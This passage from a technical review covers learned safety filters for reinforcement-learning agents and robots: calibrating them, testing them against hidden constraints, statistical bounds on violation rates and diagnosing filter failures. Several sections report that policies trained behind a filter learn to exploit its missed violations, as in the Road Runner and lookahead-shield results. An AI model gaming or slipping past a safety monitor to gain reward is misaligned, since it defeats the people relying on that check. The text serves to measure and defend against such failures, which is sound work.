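The chance that a shortcut passes the filter depends on both assumptions. If only ten of the shortcuts give more reward than the best safe route, the chance that at least one of those ten passes is about 10 percent. If all the errors have a common cause, such as one missing rule, the chance that any shortcut passes may be only 1 percent, but if one passes, they all do. To keep the chance below 5 percent for 100 independent shortcuts, the filter can let each one through with a probability of at most about 0.05 percent, which usually means blocking more harmless actions too.

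Few measured cases involve a learned constraint. The clearest comes from Saunders and colleagues, who chose easily recognised catastrophes in the games Pong and Space Invaders, such as moving the Pong paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. The Blocker prevented all of them, even when the Pong agent had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

In a third game, Road Runner, the catastrophe was dying on the first level, which can happen in many ways. The Blocker reduced deaths 50-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but the agent found situations that the Blocker misjudged. The training labels came from watching an early agent, and a policy that keeps learning reaches situations that the early agent never did. Saunders and colleagues suggest further periods of human oversight as the agent's behaviour changes.

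To balance false blocks against false permits, the designer can start with a threshold so low that the Blocker stops many harmless actions, then raise it until the agent can learn the task. This reduces false blocks, but the designer can't tell from the agent's progress alone whether it is relying on safe actions or on harmful ones that the Blocker wrongly permits.

Brorholt and colleagues measured a similar effect when the failure states were known and the shield's error came from checking too few steps ahead. In one environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding road on which it might slip into an unsafe state, then followed that road for 100 steps. When the shield checked at most 75 steps ahead, the agent took the risky road and earned a reward of 9.57, but 40.1 percent of episodes were unsafe. When the shield checked 100 steps or more ahead, the agent took the safe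 road and earned 5.12, with no unsafe episodes.

Near the gravity well, the change was more gradual. As the shield's lookahead rose from 6 to 200 steps, unsafe episodes fell from 47.1 to 1.5 percent and the reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2. With a short lookahead, the policy therefore earned much of its reward by taking risks that the shield failed to detect.

### Values left over from an earlier filter

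Correcting the filter does not immediately correct the policy. Suppose the filter permitted a forbidden shortcut early in training, and the learner came to value it at 10. The corrected filter blocks the shortcut and makes the robot take a detour worth 7. If the learner updates only the value of the executed action, the shortcut keeps its value of 10 and the policy continues to propose it.

Goodall and Belardinelli solve this by moving the value of every rejected action towards zero. They assume that rewards are never negative, so no permitted action can have a value below zero. If each rejection moves the value a tenth of the way to zero, a value of 10 falls to 9, 8.1, 7.29 and then 6.56, at which point the policy prefers the detour.

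The same fix prolongs the effect of a false block. Suppose the filter blocked a harmless short route for so long that the route's value fell to about zero, then permitted it again after new evidence. With the same update rule, the robot must complete the route 12 times before the route's value exceeds 7. If the policy chooses randomly between the two routes on 5 percent of deliveries, it takes the short one on 2.5 percent, so the 12 trips take about 480 deliveries. The designer can shorten this delay by raising an action's value when the filter starts to permit it.

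Other training methods that make a policy avoid corrections could have a similar effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) penalises corrections in the training loss, like some methods in the previous section. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the policy trains with the same filter it will have when deployed, and learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. The policy and filter then work together more smoothly, but the policy also learns to avoid whatever the filter wrongly blocks.

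Relaxing the filter during training also violates the theorem's assumption that the filter never changes. In three of the five environments that Brorholt and colleagues tested, updating the shield temporarily lowered the agent's reward. The first update was the most disruptive because it changed the permitted actions most, and the reward recovered as the policy adapted to the new shield.

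## Testing whether the filter is good enough

A policy trained behind a filter may earn a high reward because the filter permits the right actions or because it misses violations. To tell which, the designer needs tests in which someone knows the true constraint. These tests should start with the posterior over constraints, because its errors affect every later stage.

### Check the posterior on new data

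Suppose the posterior gives each of 40 patches of floor a probability of about 0.25 of being forbidden. If someone who knows the building labels the patches, about 10 should be forbidden. If 20 are, the posterior understates the risk, because chance alone would rarely produce more than 15.

Held-out demonstrations, which the learner has not used, are easier to get than labels. The filter should allow nearly everything the drivers did in them. The designer should hold out all the recordings of some drivers, preferably drivers who had a different instructor from the rest, because each driver repeats the same habits across recordings.

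A filter that blocks nothing also passes this test, and learned constraints can closely reproduce the demonstrated behaviour even when many of them are false. This could happen with fewer than 10 demonstrations in the grid-world experiments in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### Hide a known constraint in a simulator

Liu and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers obey, so their benchmark adds known constraints to simulated environments and trains experts to obey them. A tester can build the filter from the experts' demonstrations alone, then check each of its decisions against the constraints, which were hidden from the learner. The false-permit rate is the share of forbidden actions that the filter passes, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks or replaces. Some simulated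 experts should break the constraints or take habitual detours, as real drivers do.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) reports both rates for filters that use camera images. A planner pushed a ball through a simulated maze with a randomly placed block, and touching a wall or the block counted as a failure. The filters learned from labels rather than demonstrations, but the comparison with the truth works the same way. Mootz and colleagues set each filter's threshold to accept about 2 percent of hazardous actions.

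| What the filter reads | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's latent state | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| The same, trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The first filter could not detect the block. Mootz and colleagues tested it on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair. It still met the overall limit because most hazards involved the walls. Testers should therefore report false permits separately for each kind of violation.

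Designers can also check whether the filter's input holds enough information before they build the filter. Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latent states and actions into cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell can avoid every recorded hazard only by refusing all the safe actions in the same cells. These made up 96 to 97 percent of safe actions for the first input and 44 to 46 percent for the separate encoder. The figures depend on cell size, and a trained classifier can make distinctions within a cell, but not between situations whose inputs are identical.

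### Measure the cost in reward

The tester then runs one policy with and without the learned filter from the same starting states. A third run uses a perfect filter, which applies the hidden rule exactly, to separate the reward lost to the rule from the reward lost to the learned filter's errors. If the parcel robot's reward per delivery is 10 without a filter, 7 with the perfect filter and 6 with the learned one, the rule lowers the reward by 3 and the errors lower it by another 1.

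The intervention rate is a poor substitute for this comparison. In the maze, the planner reached 72 percent of the reachable goals without a filter and 39 percent with the first filter. With the separate encoder, it again reached 72 percent, even though the filter braked at least once in 57 percent of those episodes.

The size of the corrections matters too, and a small correction early in a run may avoid a large one later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) therefore measures total intervention effort over a whole run. Its filter, which learns to predict future corrections, used about 50 percent less effort than an ordinary barrier filter across 100 collision-avoidance tests.

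Detecting a small difference in success rate takes many trials. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a success rate of 60 percent from one of 70 percent takes about 356 independent trials per policy, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference.

### Start the fallback where it takes over

The safety proof in the overview by Wang and colleagues requires the monitor to accept the fallback's actions. A tester can check this by submitting those actions to the monitor as proposals.

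The tester next checks whether the fallback works from the states where it will take over. A braking controller that works from a standstill may fail at full speed beside a wall. The tester can record the state at every intervention, restart the simulator from each one and run the fallback many times. These runs are also judged against the hidden rule, so a robot that stops smoothly on a forbidden patch fails.

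Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, tested a balancing controller as the fallback for a walking humanoid robot. They pushed the simulated robot, then ran the fallback 100 times from each resulting state to label whether it could recover. They separately tested the monitor and fallback together, with 4,096 trials at each level of disturbance. With pushes of up to 0.3 seconds, the combined system reduced the fall rate from 12.2 to 8.9 percent. The monitor predicted all the remaining falls, so better detection alone would not have prevented them.

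For a walking policy degraded by sensor noise and blackouts, the monitor reduced falls from 47.8 to 20.8 percent but triggered in 95 percent of trials. A fallback tested only with a good policy may therefore have to take over far more often when the policy is bad.

### Repeat the tests with the trained policy

A policy trained behind the filter proposes different actions and may learn to exploit false permits, so error rates measured with another policy no longer apply. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and left calibration on a planner's proposals for future work. After training, the tester should freeze the policy, the filter and the posterior, then repeat all the measurements on new hidden constraints.

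Evaluations should also count false blocks per run, because a rate of 1 percent per harmless step means that 63 percent of runs with 100 such steps contain at least one false block. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) measures false interventions this way for a training method in which each intervention ends the episode. A false intervention prevents the method from observing the rest of the episode, whereas a missed intervention only weakens the learning signal.

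### How many runs a claim needs

If each run breaks the rule with probability p, then n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability equals 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the 3/n rule comes from the natural logarithm of 20. Twenty runs without a violation support only a claim that the violation rate is below 13.9 percent. It takes 300 such runs to support a claim of below 1 percent, and 3,000 to support below 0.1 percent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who report no complications.

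If violations occur, the tester can account for them with the Clopper–Pearson bound, which *CORE-RL* (2026) uses to certify learned policies. With k violations in n runs, the upper bound is the violation probability per run at which there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing k or fewer violations. One violation in 300 runs raises the bound from 1 to about 1.6 percent, and bringing it back down to 1 percent takes 473 runs in total with no further violations. The tester has to fix the number of runs in advance and restart the count from zero if the filter is repaired after a violation.

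Independent tests are harder to get when the constraint is learned. Suppose the robot completes 3,000 runs without a violation in a simulated building with one hidden rule. Those runs support a claim about that building, but they test only once whether the learner can infer rules. If the tester uses ten hidden rules and sees no violations, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of rules that the learner gets dangerously wrong is still 26 percent.

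The false-permit rate has a similar problem, because only forbidden proposals count towards it. If 1 in 1,000 proposals is forbidden, the tester needs about 300,000 proposals to see 300 forbidden ones. Submitting forbidden actions on purpose is faster, but the result then depends on which ones the tester thinks of.

### Why most blocks can be false

Suppose 1 in 1,000 proposed actions is forbidden, and the filter catches 99 percent of those and stops 2 percent of harmless actions. A million proposals then lead to the following decisions:

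| | Number | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 19,980 | 979,020 |

About 95 percent of the blocks (19,980 of 20,970) are false. An operator who investigates 21 blocks will find about one that was justified, and may reasonably conclude that the filter is usually wrong. If the operator then overrides every block, all 990 caught violations go through.

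Catching the last 1 percent of forbidden actions would hardly change the proportion of blocks that are false. For half the blocks to be justified, the false-block rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent. Training the policy can raise the proportion of false blocks even if the filter stays the same. If the policy learns to propose only one forbidden action in 10,000 and the filter's error rates don't change, 99.5 percent of blocks are false.

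A test in which hazardous actions are common understates the share of refusals that will be false when such actions are rare. In the maze data, 17 percent of the random actions were hazardous, and about 45 percent of the refusals by the best of the three filters were false. If only 1 action in 1,000 were hazardous and the filter's error rates stayed the same, more than 99 percent of its refusals would be false.

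### Guarantees against unnecessary interventions

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* calculates how many samples its filter needs to be ε-restrictive, the property defined in the first section. The filter draws N random control sequences starting from the state the proposed action would lead to, and intervenes only if none of them keeps the system safe.

Suppose more than 10 percent of possible draws are safe. The probability that N draws all miss them is below 0.9ᴺ, which is less than 10⁻¹⁶ for 350 draws. An intervention is therefore very strong evidence that at most 10 percent of draws are safe. The paper uses a more general theorem, which requires

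N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

to show with confidence 1 − β that the safe share is at most ε. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this gives 757 samples.

The researchers checked the result on a grid of robot positions. At each of the 4,672 positions where the filter intervened, they drew another 100,000 sequences, and no position had more than 0.39 percent safe sequences. A version that concentrated its samples around a single route also met the limit, but it intervened at 5,730 positions and left the robot stuck before its goal. The guarantee covers only what this way of sampling is likely to find, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not measure restrictiveness in absolute terms.

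The guarantee does not rule out false blocks in practice either. In 100 simulated intersections with five vehicles each, the filter prevented all 15 collisions but intervened in 38 cases, 23 of which would have ended safely without it. The guarantee also depends on the failure set being correct. When the constraint is learned, the tester should therefore judge the additional sequences by the hidden rule in a simulator.

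*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) more directly limits false blocks by a filter on a language model's text. It counts an intervention as an error if the model's response would have been safe without it, and uses a conformal method to set a threshold that controls the rate of these errors. The same idea suits a filter learned from demonstrations, because careful drivers provide many examples of permitted actions, although the policy may propose actions that differ from theirs.

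A limit on false blocks can conflict with a limit on false permits. Suppose the limit on false blocks requires the filter to pass every action with a score below 0.08, and the limit on false permits requires it to block every action with a score above 0.03. No threshold satisfies both, so the designer must find a more informative score or relax one of the limits.

### What evaluations leave out

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) reviews how researchers evaluate the decision to let a learned system's action reach the hardware. It finds that many studies measure task success, while fewer examine whether an independent check should have allowed each action. The review, written by the head of the company STATE16, proposes measures for this but does not test them on a filter.

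Whether a filter is good enough depends partly on timing. If it refuses 95 of 100 forbidden proposals but 15 of those refusals arrive after the motors have committed to the movement, it intervenes in time in only 80 percent of cases. In Or's example, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin, and a quarter-second delay accounts for 0.30 metres of that.

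Another measure is how much of the violation remains after the filter intervenes. If the limit is 1 m/s and the filter cuts the speed from 3 to 1.2 m/s, a violation of 0.2 m/s remains. Or also recommends testing with outdated or corrupted sensor data, and recording the evidence, software versions and reason behind each decision so that investigators can reconstruct it.

All the error rates in the review require an oracle that labels each proposed action as valid or invalid. For an unwritten rule, such an oracle exists only in a simulator with a hidden constraint or where people can supply reliable labels.

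### Diagnosing a filter in use

A filter can intervene constantly because its monitor raises false alarms. One monitor that Feng and colleagues used for comparison triggered on more than 86 percent of harmless states, which would have kept the robot from walking normally.

A filter can make a system oscillate or diverge without leaving the safe set, so a count of violations misses these failures. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) simulates one system with three barrier gains. At a gain of 0.8, the position settled after the filter acted once. At 2, the filter kept switching on and off while the oscillation slowly died out, and at 4 the position diverged. The system stayed in its safe set at all three gains. Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026) show in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear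 Systems* that this can happen even with two state variables and a controller that is stable without the filter. Small fluctuations near the boundary can also switch the constraint on and off rapidly, which wears out the motors, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026).

A filter that never intervenes during an evaluation may still be needed, because the evaluation may not have tested it. In *Causal Scene Narration* (2026), a driving supervisor's two monitoring rules never fired on the benchmark. The supervisor's entire effect came from a separate limit on steering and throttle, so the experiment did not test the switch to the fallback.

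When failures rise after a new policy release, *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) advises comparing outcomes by hardware, calibration and software version. If every robot in a fleet received the new policy but only those with new brakes fail, the brakes are the first thing to check, because a safety boundary learned on robots with the old brakes may reflect their stopping distance.

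| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant interventions | Blocking threshold too low; posterior too uncertain; learned constraint too broad; policy trained without the filter | Replay held-out harmless actions; compare blocks with a hidden constraint; test a policy trained behind the filter |
| Oscillation at the boundary | Barrier gain too high; noise that switches the constraint on and off | Repeat the run in simulation with a lower gain, then without noise |
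| No interventions at all | Policy proposes nothing forbidden; filter disconnected; monitor cannot detect the relevant feature | Submit actions known to be forbidden; use pairs of scenes that differ only in that feature |
| Violations only after retraining | Policy exploits false permits; calibration data no longer match its proposals | Run old and new policies under the same hidden constraints; label new proposals and recalibrate |
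| Failures after a change of hardware | Boundary or fallback depends on the old brakes, steering or sensors | Compare outcomes by configuration; recompute the safe set; retest the fallback from takeover states |
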